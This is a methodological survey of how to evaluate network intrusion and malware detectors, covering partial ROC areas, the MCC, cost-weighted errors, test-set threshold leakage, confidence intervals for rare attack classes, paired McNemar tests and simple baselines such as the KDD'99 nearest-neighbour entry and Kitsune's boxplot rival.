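Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, compared eleven detectors at a false positive rate set in advance at 0.1%. The study added simulated attacks, such as drifting sensors and replayed readings, to normal recordings from a simulated chemical plant and a real test facility cooled by liquid sodium. Blakely rejected the PR area because it covers thresholds that an operator would never select, and F1 because it describes a single threshold that is not tied to an alarm rate. At the second of four severity levels, the classical statistical detectors found every instance of six of the seven attack types in the simulator. Detection rates fell unevenly on the real facility, although detectors that ranked high on one process tended to rank high on the other at every operating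 point in the study.

A partial area is a compromise between one operating point and the whole curve. Arp and colleagues recommend drawing ROC curves only up to a false positive rate that analysts could cope with, and computing the area up to that limit. There are at least two ways to scale the result. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026), a study of industrial control systems, divides the area by the limit, which gives the average recall over false positive rates from 0 to 1%. Zhao, Di Monda and colleagues (2026), in *Network Intrusion Detection Adaptability under Spurious Labels*, use a standardized version in which random scores get 0.5 and perfect ones get 1. With A for the area up to the limit r, the formula is

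partial area = ½ × (1 + (A − r²/2) / (r − r²/2))

If a detector has a recall of 0.60 at every false positive rate up to 1%, then A is 0.006. The first method gives 0.60 and the second gives 0.80. A reader who mistakes the second figure for recall would think the detector misses 20% of attacks, when it misses 40%.

Zhao and colleagues' results show why the number of benign examples matters. Each of their 100 test rounds used 40 flows per class, and only one class was benign. One false alarm therefore gives a false positive rate of 2.5%, and no round can measure a rate between 0 and 2.5%. The partial area up to a 1% false positive rate depends on the recall with no false alarms and on the line the software draws from there to the next point. Averaging over 100 rounds makes the figure more stable, but the average still includes no measurement at 1%.

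Partial ROC areas and recall at a fixed false-positive rate can still rank detectors differently from the full ROC area. In *Bytes to Threats* (2026), for example, the malware detector with the slightly higher ROC area produced more false positives and more false negatives at its threshold.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

Some researchers prefer a score that uses all four outcomes at one threshold. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the true labels and the predicted ones:

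MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for perfect predictions, about 0 for random ones and −1 if every prediction is wrong. Classifier B from the first section, with 8 true positives, 2 false negatives, 20 false positives and 970 true negatives, has an MCC of 7,720 / 16,415 = 0.47. Classifier A, which labels everything benign, has an accuracy of 99%, but its MCC is 0/0, which software usually reports as 0.

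The main attraction of the MCC is that a classifier that always gives the same answer gets no credit, whichever class is larger. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, made random predictions on data with between 1% and 99% positives. The MCC stayed at its chance value throughout, while F1 and the PR area rose with the share of positives. Arp and colleagues recommend the MCC when a test set contains an unrealistically large share of attacks, because precision and recall can then mislead.

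That recommendation is doubtful, because the MCC also depends on the base rate. With recall R, false positive rate F, base rate π and q for the share of events that the detector flags, the formula becomes

MCC = (R − F) × √(π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q)))

The table applies it to classifier B, with R fixed at 0.80 and F at 0.02.

| Base rate | Precision | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
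| 1% | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 0.1% | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

The MCC falls more slowly than precision or F1, but it would still make the detector look much better on a balanced test set than on a working network. In a smaller example from Saito and Rehmsmeier, the MCC fell from 0.20 to 0.17 when only the class balance changed. They preferred precision because a precision of 0.33 means that a third of the alerts are real, while an MCC of 0.17 has no such immediate meaning.

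Hermary and colleagues add that the MCC can be unstable under extreme imbalance because it depends on a threshold, and that it can be harder to interpret because it treats the classes symmetrically. They also rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.5 is chance on their scale but moderately good on the usual one. A paper therefore has to state which scale it uses.

In Arp and colleagues' experiment with the DREBIN detector, accuracy barely changed when the detector began to miss more malware, while the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) fell from 0.963 to 0.876. The MCC is a better single number than accuracy, but readers learn more from recall and precision.

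### Weighting errors by cost

None of these scores accounts for the fact that one error can do more harm than another. Expected-cost scores assign a weight to each kind of error and average the weights over the test examples. The KDD'99 contest ranked its entries this way, using a cost matrix with a weight for every pair of true and predicted class. The table groups these weights by kind of error. Correct labels have a weight of zero.

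| Error | Price |
|---|---|
| R2L attack labelled normal | 4 |
| U2R attack labelled normal | 3 |
| DoS connection labelled normal | 2 |
| Probe labelled normal | 1 |
| DoS connection labelled a probe | 1 |
| Attack given any other wrong attack label | 2 |
| Normal connection labelled a probe | 1 |
| Normal connection given any other attack label | 2 |

The winning entry had an average cost of 0.2331 per connection. A program that labelled every test connection DoS would average 0.5220, because 74% of the connections are DoS. One of the 24 entries did worse than this, with an average of 0.9414. Elkan gives 0.5220 as the average cost of labelling every connection a probe, but the correct figure from the cost matrix is 1.04.

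The penalties in this matrix are hard to defend. Missing an R2L connection counts as much as wrongly labelling two normal connections R2L, whereas a hospital might consider the miss several hundred times as bad as one false alarm. Elkan's results page doesn't explain why a missed R2L attack has a higher penalty than a missed U2R attack, although U2R gives the intruder full control of the machine.

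Researchers can reduce the problem by testing whether their conclusion holds when they weight the errors differently. For example, the KDD'99 winner missed 2,330 fewer attacks than the nearest-neighbour entry and raised 60 more false alarms. Counting only these two kinds of error, the nearest-neighbour entry would rank higher only if a false alarm were weighted more than about 39 times as heavily as a missed attack. That weighting is implausible, so this ranking doesn't depend on the exact weights. Saito and Rehmsmeier describe a graphical version of the same check, the cost curve, which plots a classifier's expected cost over many combinations of base rate and error weights.

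A threshold can also be based on the costs of errors. If a score is a well-calibrated probability p that an event is an attack, an alert is worth raising when p times the cost of a miss exceeds (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. If a miss costs 10 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09.

*Risk-Calibrated Bayesian Streaming Intrusion Detection with SRE-Aligned Decisions* (2025) uses the same costs and gets a threshold of 0.91. It assumes that a false alert takes one minute of a team's time, that a missed intrusion causes ten minutes of downtime, and that 1% of events are incidents, and its formula uses all three. The formula is correct for a score computed as if attacks and benign events were equally common, but the paper's detector compares the threshold with the probability of an incident given the data so far. If that probability already accounts for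 the 1% base rate, the formula counts the base rate twice, and the detector will fail to alert in many cases where an alert would have been justified.

Ten minutes is also a low estimate of the harm from a missed intrusion, since it leaves out stolen data. If a miss were counted as 1,000 minutes, the paper's formula would give a threshold of 0.09. The estimate for a miss is usually the least certain number in the calculation, and here changing it moves the threshold across almost the whole scale.

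### Why a threshold chosen on the test data inflates results

A researcher with labelled test data can try every threshold and report the best result. For the ten events, the highest F1 is 0.80, at any threshold between 0.35 and 0.48. Part of that score is luck, because the threshold was chosen to fit these ten events and may do worse on the next ten. Even a detector with random scores would get an F1 of at least 0.57 this way, since flagging every event gives that. An operator has no labels for future traffic and can't choose a threshold this way.

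Some published methods use the test labels less obviously. *VAE-Inf* sets the threshold from the share of rare examples in the data. On a credit card dataset with 0.17% fraud, each method therefore flags the 0.17% of transactions with the highest scores. When the number of alerts equals the number of frauds, there are as many false alarms as missed frauds, so precision, recall and F1 are equal. This treats the methods alike, but a bank would have to know its fraud rate to do the same.

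*Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) audited nine published intrusion detectors that model how the processes, files and network connections on a computer interact. Four used test labels to choose part of the system, which can inflate the reported scores. The code for one of them, MAGIC, picks its threshold from the precision-recall curve of the test data, although its paper describes a threshold based on the false positive rate. Two others, Orthrus and Velox, use test results to decide which checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) to keep.

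Moon and colleagues measured how much choosing a checkpoint by its test result inflates the score. They trained 40 models in each of four configurations and scored each model at both its best checkpoint on the test set and its last checkpoint. The score resembles average precision but is based on how many attack campaigns the detector finds. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was between 0.16 and 0.33 lower at the last checkpoint, which is chosen without the test labels. The four configurations ranked in the same order either way. Using the checkpoint that worked best for the other 39 models changed the average by at most 0.04 compared with the last checkpoint, so most of the inflation came from picking the checkpoint where each model happened to score best.

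A paper can avoid the problem by fixing the threshold before it touches the test labels:

1. Set aside validation data, separate from both the training and the test data.
2. Choose a rule in advance, such as a false positive rate of 0.1%.
3. Find the threshold that meets the rule on the benign validation events, and state how many there were.
4. Apply that threshold to the test data, and report the counts, the recall and the false positive rate that it actually produced.
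5. Add the curves for readers who would choose another threshold.

The number of validation events in step 3 can set the false alarm rate without anyone choosing it. Many detectors raise an alert when a score exceeds the highest score in the benign validation data. If the validation and test events come from the same source and no scores tie, a new benign event exceeds the highest of N validation scores with probability 1 / (N + 1). With 999 validation events, a network with 100,000 benign events a day would have about 100 false alarms a day. When Moon and colleagues set the threshold using only part of the validation day, with the same detector and test scores, the median number of false positives rose from 2 to 464.

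A threshold fixed in advance can still miss its target. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) set thresholds on three simulated environments, aiming for ten false positives a day, and applied them to seven others. The detectors kept their ranking and most of their recall, but they averaged slightly more than ten false positives a day and exceeded the target by more on some days. *Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection* (2026) also fixed its models, thresholds and main criteria before scoring each held-out attack campaign. The gap between the intended and measured false positive rates is then worth reporting, because it shows how far an operator can rely on the threshold. A table that gives only "recall at 0.1%" leaves out this gap.

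## How far a score on a rare class can be trusted

Recall on a test set estimates the share of future attacks that the detector would find. When a class has only a handful of test examples, the estimate can be far from the truth. For example, in their November 2026 study of the ST-GAT detector, Parkar and colleagues took test windows of 20 consecutive flows from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a dataset of simulated company traffic. ST-GAT found all 9 windows from GoldenEye and all 3 from Slowloris, two tools for overloading web servers, and never gave either label to other traffic, so both classes had an F1 of 1.0000. It also found 33 of the 36 windows from infiltration, in which an attacker takes over a machine inside the network and uses it to attack others.

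Parkar and colleagues warn that the perfect scores come from very few windows, so a single error would lower them substantially, and that the scores don't prove the scarcity of attack data has been solved. A confidence interval quantifies the uncertainty that comes from having so few windows.

### Intervals for recall

Suppose a detector finds each GoldenEye window with a probability of 0.9. It would find all nine windows, and so get a perfect score, in 0.9⁹, or about 39%, of tests. With a true recall of 0.7, it would do so in 4% of tests.

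A 95% confidence interval is a range of true recalls that are reasonably compatible with the observed counts. If researchers repeated the test many times on new samples, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true recall. The textbook formula is r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n), where r is the measured recall and n is the number of test samples in the class. It fails for a perfect score because the interval has no width when r = 1.

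Two other methods avoid this problem. If the detector finds x of n attacks, so that r = x/n, and z is 1.96, the Wilson interval is

(r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For infiltration, r is 0.917 and n is 36. The formula gives (0.970 ± 0.105) / 1.107, or 78% to 97%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval comes directly from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of hits. Its lower limit is the true recall at which x or more hits would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the true recall at which x or fewer hits would have that probability. Software computes the limits as quantiles of the beta distribution:

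lower limit = B⁻¹(0.025; x, n − x + 1)

upper limit = B⁻¹(0.975; x + 1, n − x)

If the detector finds all n attacks in the test set, the 95% Clopper-Pearson confidence interval for its recall runs from 0.025^(1/n) to 1. For nine out of nine, the lower limit is 0.66.

| Class | Windows found | Wilson interval | Clopper-Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowloris | 3 of 3 | 44–100% | 29–100% |
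| GoldenEye | 9 of 9 | 70–100% | 66–100% |
| SlowHTTPTest (a similar tool) | 31 of 32 | 84–99% | 84–100% |
| Infiltration | 33 of 36 | 78–97% | 78–98% |
| Botnet | 64 of 64 | 94–100% | 94–100% |

The GoldenEye result is compatible with a detector that misses a third of GoldenEye windows. ST-GAT's recall is 100% on GoldenEye and 92% on infiltration, but the GoldenEye interval contains the whole infiltration interval, so the test doesn't show that ST-GAT is better at finding GoldenEye than infiltration.

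Clopper-Pearson 95% intervals contain the true value at least 95% of the time, but they are often wider than necessary. Wilson intervals contain it closer to 95% of the time on average, but sometimes less than 95%. The choice matters only for the smallest classes, where Clopper-Pearson is safer for claiming a minimum recall. A paper should state which method it used.

A small class can be enough to show that a detector does badly. The winning KDD'99 entry recognized 30 of 228 U2R attacks, which gives a Wilson interval of 9% to 18% for its recall. Even 18% would be a failure, so more data isn't needed to reach that conclusion.

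The same formulas work for precision. ST-GAT labelled 44 windows as infiltration, and 33 of those labels were correct, so the Wilson interval for its precision is 61% to 85%. This interval applies only at the test set's base rate. F1 is not a simple proportion, so researchers usually compute its interval with the bootstrap. They draw a new test set of the same size from the old one, at random and with replacement, and recompute the score. They repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. The bootstrap fails for perfect scores, because resampling nine hits and no misses can only produce hits, which gives an interval of zero width.

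### How many benign examples a low false positive rate needs

If a detector's true false positive rate is F, it raises no false alarms on n independent benign events with a probability of (1 − F)ⁿ. To support the claim that the rate is below F with 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F)

| Claimed false positive rate | Benign examples needed, with no false alarms |
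|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A single false alarm raises the requirement for a 0.1% claim from 2,995 examples to 4,742.

The rule of three is a shortcut for the same calculation. After n benign events without a false alarm, the true false positive rate F could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small F, ln(1 − F) is about −F. A detector that raises no false alarms on 1,000 benign events could still have a false positive rate of 0.3%, or 300 false alarms a day on a network with 100,000 daily benign events.

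These limits are one-sided, with the whole 5% on the side of high false positive rates, while the recall intervals above are two-sided, with 2.5% at each end. A one-sided lower limit for nine out of nine would be 72% instead of 66%. With a one-sided limit, a claim that recall is at least 90% requires 29 independent attacks with none missed.

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues calculated these sample sizes for their reconstruction of quantum detectors. The largest benign test set behind their main intervals had 9,251 examples, too few to support a false-alarm rate of 0.01% even if a detector raised no false alarms. One detector raised 12 false alarms on 6,000 benign examples, a measured rate of 0.2% with an upper limit of 0.32%.

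An upper limit on an error rate is most useful when the error count is zero. The text-based detector of Abbasi and colleagues flagged none of 825 benign sessions, and they reported an upper limit of 0.4% on its false-positive rate. Its measured precision was 1, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision could be as low as 0.77.

The same uncertainty affects a threshold set on validation data. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (Alemayehu, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 20,000 benign validation windows and a target false-alarm rate of 1%. A threshold that produces 200 false alarms on the validation data will exceed 1% on new data about half the time, even if all the windows are independent. To keep that probability at 5%, the threshold can produce at most 176 false alarms on the validation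 data.

### Why flows from one attack count for less

All of these calculations treat test examples as independent. Flows from one attack are not independent, because they come from one attacker running one tool with one configuration against one victim. If a detector recognizes one of these flows, it will probably recognize most of the others.

A formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent examples would give as much information as n examples that come in groups of m. The estimate is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two examples in the same group. With a correlation of 0.5, a test set of 1,000 flows from ten sessions of 100 flows each gives about as much information as 20 independent flows.

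ST-GAT's rare classes come from only a few attack runs. According to the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS*, one machine ran GoldenEye against a server for 43 minutes, and another ran Slowloris against the same server for 41 minutes later that morning. The infiltration traffic comes from four runs by one attacker against two victims. Parkar and colleagues kept each flow within one window, but they assigned whole windows to the training, validation and test sets at random. About 42 other windows from the same GoldenEye run should therefore be in the training data. The nine hits show that ST-GAT recognizes more of an attack it has already seen. Counted by attack, the result is one out of one, and the lower Clopper-Pearson limit is 2.5%.

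Alemayehu and colleagues measured how dependence between test windows affects confidence intervals for a detector that combines a small neural network with a short decision tree. They used a moving-block bootstrap, which resamples blocks of consecutive windows instead of single windows. On one dataset, CICIoT23, the Wilson interval for the false positive rate was 0.83% to 1.18%, and the block interval was 0.42% to 1.74%. For accuracy, the block interval was 4.3 times as wide as the Wilson interval. Since the width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the 469,029 test windows estimated accuracy only about as precisely as 25,000 independent windows would.

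Most of that loss comes from the overlap between windows. Each window has 16 records and shares 15 of them with the next, so the same data would make only about 29,000 windows without overlap. The loss was far larger when Alemayehu and colleagues tested the detector on a separate day of attacks from CIC-DDoS2019, where 306,051 windows were equivalent to about 1,900 independent ones. That is a tenth of the number there would be without overlap, so removing the overlap would not have solved the problem.

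Researchers can allow for dependence by resampling groups:

1. Group the test examples by attack session, host or capture file.
2. Draw groups at random, with repeats, until there are as many as in the original test set.
3. Recompute each score from all the examples in those groups.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the middle 95% of the scores.

Alemayehu and colleagues used the 17 files of CIC-DDoS2019 to calculate an interval for the false positive rate, which was 0.61% on the test set. The interval was wide, from 0.16% to 1.78%, because a few files contained most of the false alarms.

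The right group to resample depends on the data. *MARS* (Choi, 2026), a study of malware detection with language models, uses as its groups the 1,001 clusters of near-identical files among 1,195 programs. Abbasi and colleagues resampled their recorded agent sessions by the task the user had set.

When the data don't identify sessions, blocks of consecutive records can be used instead, but the block length affects the intervals. In *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks* (2026), half of the attack runs had at most two records and the longest had 2,522. The intervals for the PR areas of two versions of a detector overlapped with blocks of 2,600 records but not with blocks of 100.

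Resampling needs a reasonable number of groups, and seventeen files are few. No method can estimate the variation between attacks from a single GoldenEye run. When there are too few groups, a paper can still report the number of distinct attacks in the test set and how many of them raised at least one alert.

### What seeds and folds measure

Many papers give a score as a mean plus or minus a standard deviation over several random seeds. A seed is the starting number for the random choices in training, such as a neural network's initial weights. The standard deviation shows how much the score depends on those choices, but not how much it would change with different test attacks, because every run usually uses the same test set.

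Alemayehu and colleagues' detector had a false-negative rate of 3.13% on a separate day of attacks, with a standard deviation of 0.00 over ten seeds. The block interval for its accuracy still ran from 96.6% to 98.0%.

ST-GAT had a macro F1 of 96.65%, with a standard deviation of 0.87 points over three seeds. Parkar and colleagues reasonably treat its 0.25-point lead over a similar graph network as too small to matter, but they describe ST-GAT as significantly better than a simpler neural network 1.13 points behind. If ST-GAT missed one Slowloris window, the F1 of that class would fall to 0.80 and macro F1 would fall by 2 points, which is more than that lead. The per-class scores also come from the best of the three runs, whose macro F1 works out at 97.9%, so they are probably somewhat high.

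Running more seeds cannot correct a mistake that all the runs share. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) examines when a retrained intrusion detector should replace the one in use. In its early experiments, the retrained models used the old model's preprocessing, and replacing the detector did harm on average under heavy changes in traffic. The average harm disappeared when each retrained model had its own preprocessing. Extra seeds in the early experiments would only have measured the effect of the old preprocessing more precisely.

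Cross-validation varies both the training data and the test data, so the spread over folds reflects more sources of variation than the spread over seeds, but it is still a poor guide to uncertainty. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight ninths of their examples, so the ten scores are not independent, and dividing their standard deviation by √10 usually underestimates the standard error. Random folds also put flows from the same attack in both training and test data. With 20 attacks in five folds, each fold has about four, so its recall can change only in steps of about 25 percentage points. Reporting the total number of attacks detected over all folds, say 17 of 20, is more informative than reporting the mean and standard deviation of the five recalls.

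Researchers can use one interval to cover both the variation between training runs and the variation from the sample of test examples. Where Abbasi and colleagues had trained a detector several times, they picked one trained version at random for each bootstrap resample.

### Comparing two classifiers on the same examples

Overlapping confidence intervals do not show that two classifiers are equally good. If both ran on the same examples, such as an old and a new detector tested on the same 100 attacks, a paired comparison uses more of the information in the results.

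| | New detector finds it | New detector misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old detector finds it | 82 | 2 | 84 |
| Old detector misses it | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The Wilson intervals for the two recalls are 76% to 90% and 88% to 97%, which overlap. McNemar's test ignores the 86 attacks on which the detectors agree and looks at the other 14. If the detectors were equally good, each of these would be equally likely to favour either one, like a fair coin. With m disagreements, of which the smaller group has k, the exact two-sided p-value is

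p = 2 × (C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + ... + C(m, k)) / 2ᵐ

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from m. For a 12 to 2 split, p is 0.013, so a split this uneven would be rare between equally good detectors. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the exact form when there are fewer than 25 disagreements and an approximation when there are more.

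A paired test, which compares two classifiers on the same examples, also needs less test data. Across 40 pairs of language models, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that an unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many examples as a paired one. The reduction is largest when the two classifiers tend to fail on the same examples.

A class can also be too small for the test to distinguish any two detectors. Five disagreements that all favour one detector give a p-value of 0.06, and six give 0.03, so no detector could beat another at the usual 0.05 level on three Slowloris windows. On nine GoldenEye windows, a rival would have to miss at least six for the test to distinguish it from ST-GAT. Researchers should also run the test separately on attacks and on benign events, because otherwise most of the disagreements can come from benign events.

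A reader cannot run McNemar's test from two confusion matrices, because they don't show how many of the missed attacks were the same. In the invented example, the old detector missed 16 attacks and the new one missed 6. The p-value would be 0.002 if the old detector also missed all six that the new one missed, but 0.052 if the two never missed the same attack.

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues could not test the difference between a quantum detector that missed 716 of 11,332 attacks and a conventional one that missed 685, because the article did not include the predictions or show that both detectors were tested on the same examples. Even if they were, p could be anywhere from practically zero to about 0.4, depending on how many attacks both detectors missed. A file with each example's identifier, true label and predicted labels would make the test possible. Severo and colleagues keep each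 prediction of their detector so that others can repeat their McNemar tests.

McNemar's test also assumes independent examples. Choi prints the test's p-values only as a supplement, because the test treats near-identical files as independent, and bases the conclusions on intervals from resampled clusters. Running many tests also produces some low p-values by chance. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents respect permissions, includes 270 McNemar tests without a correction for their number. Even if there were no real effects, up to about 13 of them would be expected to have a p-value below 0.05. *SudoBench* reports each test as an independent diagnostic, so readers should not rely on any single low p-value. Abbasi and colleagues instead applied the Holm correction, which requires smaller p-values as the number of comparisons grows.

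### The objection that laboratory traffic is not a random sample

Confidence intervals assume that the test examples are a random sample from some population. The experimenters who made CSE-CIC-IDS2018 chose the attack tools and ran them on a timetable. They did not sample at random from the attacks that companies face, so it is unclear what population an interval for the GoldenEye class describes. The same applies to many benchmarks. The SudoBench paper, for example, acknowledges that its scenarios are hand-written and not a random sample.

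An interval around a score from one test set cannot account for problems that appear only in other data. In Alemayehu and colleagues' detector, the neural network alone had a false positive rate of 0.51% on one test split of CIC-DDoS2019, with a standard deviation of 0.04 percentage points over ten seeds. On the separate day of attacks, its rate was 45.3%. Alemayehu and colleagues attribute most of the increase to a file whose records are in random order, which mixed attack records into windows labelled benign.

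The interval around a score of 9 out of 9 shows how much chance alone could have affected the result if the windows were independent and typical of future attacks. If they were not, the score is less certain than the interval suggests. A result that is too uncertain to support a claim under these assumptions therefore cannot support it when they fail. This makes the interval useful for a rare class, as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty. For a class with hundreds of thousands of windows, a narrow interval can be misleading, because the main uncertainty is whether the detector would work on another network.

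Fernández-Barrios and colleagues stated that their intervals assume independent data and a fixed detector. Their main results give only the measured rates, without intervals, where an article described its figures as training results or where the detector was adjusted after the test data had been seen.

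## Baselines: what a classifier should be compared with

A detector that finds 90% of attacks may be a real advance or no better than a simple hand-written rule. To find out, researchers run baselines on the same test data, and each kind of baseline tests a different claim.

| Baseline | Example | Conclusion if the new classifier does no better |
|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | Give every record the label of the largest class | The score comes from the class sizes |
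| Single feature | Flag flows above a certain packet count | The task is easy, or one column gives the answer away |
| Simple standard model | Nearest neighbour, linear model, random forest | The added complexity gains nothing on these data |
| Best earlier method | A published detector, run again | The new method doesn't improve on earlier work |
| Detector without learning | Signatures, which are rules describing known attacks | Finding these attacks doesn't require machine learning |

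Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and judged that six had no baselines or too few. They add that comparing a method with near-copies of itself gives too little context to judge it.

### Constant answers and single features

On the DS2OS test set, a program that labels every record normal has an accuracy of 97.2%, higher than the 96.3% of Chakravorty and Elsayed's tree-based models. The program finds no attacks, so this comparison is more a reason to doubt accuracy as a score than to doubt the models.

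For the F1 of the attack class, a classifier should be compared with one that always answers "attack". That baseline has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate π, so its F1 is 2π / (1 + π), or 0.67 on a test set that is half attacks. In *Are We Shooting Flies with Cannons?*, Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2026) tested several detectors on traffic from an experimental 5G mobile network. They gave Open-Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023, 300 flows as text, 182 of them attacks. When the prompt included two labelled examples, the model called all 300 flows malicious and had an F1 of 0.75. Without the examples, it found 107 attacks, raised 29 false alarms and had an F1 of 0.67. The model therefore had a higher F1 when it flagged everything than when it could partly tell attacks from benign traffic.

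Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, used single-feature baselines to look for features that reveal the label. They fitted a one-threshold rule to each feature of the UNSW-NB15 flows, scored it on held-out data, and investigated features whose rule had an F1 above 0.90. They ended up with nine suspect features out of 38. Two of these record time to live, a counter that the sender's operating system sets and each router lowers. Different laboratory machines had generated the benign traffic and the attacks, so a classifier could use the counter to tell the machines apart without detecting any sign of an attack. When Atif and Ali removed all nine features instead of only those two, XGBoost's F1 stayed at 0.997 on the same network but rose from 0.05 to 0.81 on a different one.

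The DS2OS timestamp is an even stronger case, since it alone predicts 99.99% of the labels. Researchers should compute such figures on held-out records, because a lookup table built from a column of unique values is always perfect on the records it was built from.

### The nearest-neighbour entry in the KDD'99 contest

One contestant submitted what they called "the trusty old 1-nearest neighbor classifier" (quoted in Elkan). Its accuracy was 92.3%, compared with 92.7% for the winner. The table compares the two class by class.

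| Class | Support | Correct, winner | Correct, nearest neighbour | Precision, winner | Precision, nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 60,593 | 60,262 | 60,322 | 74.6% | 72.5% |
| Probe | 4,166 | 3,471 | 3,125 | 64.8% | 83.9% |
| DoS | 229,853 | 223,226 | 223,633 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| U2R | 228 | 30 | 8 | 71.4% | 88.9% |
| R2L | 16,189 | 1,360 | 95 | 98.8% | 92.2% |

The winner labelled 1,166 more connections correctly overall. It correctly labelled 1,265 more R2L attacks, 346 more probes and 22 more U2R attacks, but 407 fewer DoS connections and 60 fewer normal ones. A reader who saw only the accuracies would think the more elaborate method had achieved almost nothing, although most of its gains were in the class with the highest penalty for a miss.

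The nearest-neighbour entry does better than the winner on one class, probes, with an F1 of 0.79 against 0.73, because the winner labelled 1,328 DoS connections as probes and the nearest-neighbour entry only 76. The winner also missed 92% of the R2L attacks, so a classifier can beat a baseline by a large margin and still be a poor detector.

Only eight of the other 23 entries in Elkan's ranked list had a lower average cost, the contest's own score, than the simple baseline (Elkan's text says nine). Six of those eight were ahead by more than chance would explain. The other 15 entries did worse than the baseline.

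More recent results also need a baseline row for every class. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), a random forest baseline had an accuracy of 99.98%, and two neural networks had 99.36% and 99.06%. On UDP floods, which overwhelm a machine with packets, the random forest scored 96.7% and the networks scored 51.8% and 34.3%. If the paper had reported only accuracy, readers would have seen a gap of less than one percentage point between the baseline and each network.

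### Two simple detectors that beat neural networks

Arp and colleagues tested whether simple baselines would have changed the conclusions about two well-known neural systems.

The first system, Kitsune, looks for unusual network traffic. It computes 115 features for each packet and passes them to 12 small neural networks, whose outputs go to a final one. The test data were a 119-minute recording of a Wi-Fi network with three PCs and nine connected devices, in which the Mirai botnet malware begins to spread. Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune with a boxplot rule, a standard way of spotting outliers that needs no neural network:

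1. Count the packets in a sliding window of 10 seconds.
2. On clean traffic, find the quartiles of these counts, Q1 and Q3.
3. Flag every packet in a window whose count is below Q1 − 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1) or above Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1).

The second system, VulDeePecker, searches source code for security flaws. Arp and colleagues used 39,757 code snippets, of which 10,444 contained a flaw in handling memory buffers. Their baselines were a linear support vector machine (SVM) that uses counts of short runs of symbols, and AutoSklearn, a library that automatically searches for a good combination of standard models.

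| Task | Detector | ROC area | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai traffic | Kitsune | 0.968 | 0.882 | 0.1% |
| Mirai traffic | Boxplot rule | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.1% |
| Flawed code | VulDeePecker | 0.984 | 0.818 | 2.9% |
| Flawed code | Linear SVM | 0.986 | 0.963 | 2.9% |
| Flawed code | AutoSklearn | 0.982 | 0.894 | 2.9% |

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, Kitsune misses 118 of every 1,000 malicious packets and the boxplot rule misses four. The rule works because the attack changes the volume of traffic greatly. Benign activity also appears to stop when the attack begins, 74 minutes into the recording, which suggests a fault in how the data were made. In a real network, an infection would probably be a tiny share of the traffic.

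In the code experiment, the ROC areas of VulDeePecker and the linear SVM differ by only 0.002, but at the same false positive rate VulDeePecker misses 182 of every 1,000 flawed snippets and the SVM misses 37. AutoSklearn has the lowest ROC area of the three but finds more flaws than VulDeePecker. The SVM has about one eighteenth as many parameters as VulDeePecker and uses runs of three symbols, ignoring the order in which the runs occur. Arp and colleagues infer that VulDeePecker probably also ignores the order of the code and relies on combinations of particular symbols. Some of these are artefacts, such as buffer sizes that occur almost only in snippets without flaws. The SVM may depend on the same artefacts, so its higher recall does not guarantee that it would find flaws in other code.

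Arp and colleagues write that, without a suitable baseline, the Kitsune experiment could not justify the neural system's complexity. They add that the test doesn't show that a boxplot rule can detect Mirai in the wild, or that Kitsune can't detect other attacks. They also say they chose these systems as representative examples and do not mean to criticize them specifically.

### A quantum detector and a random forest

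Elsedimy and colleagues, in an article that Fernández-Barrios and colleagues examined, compared a quantum support vector machine with four conventional models. Each model's test confusion matrix contains 9,251 benign examples and 11,332 attacks. The quantum model had a lower false positive rate than logistic regression, nearest neighbour and a single decision tree, and its recall was 4.6 to 6.9 percentage points higher.

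The fourth comparison, with a random forest, is less clear. The quantum model raised 308 false alarms and missed 716 attacks, while the random forest raised 636 and missed 685. If Elsedimy and colleagues had left out the random forest, the quantum model would have beaten every baseline on both measures.

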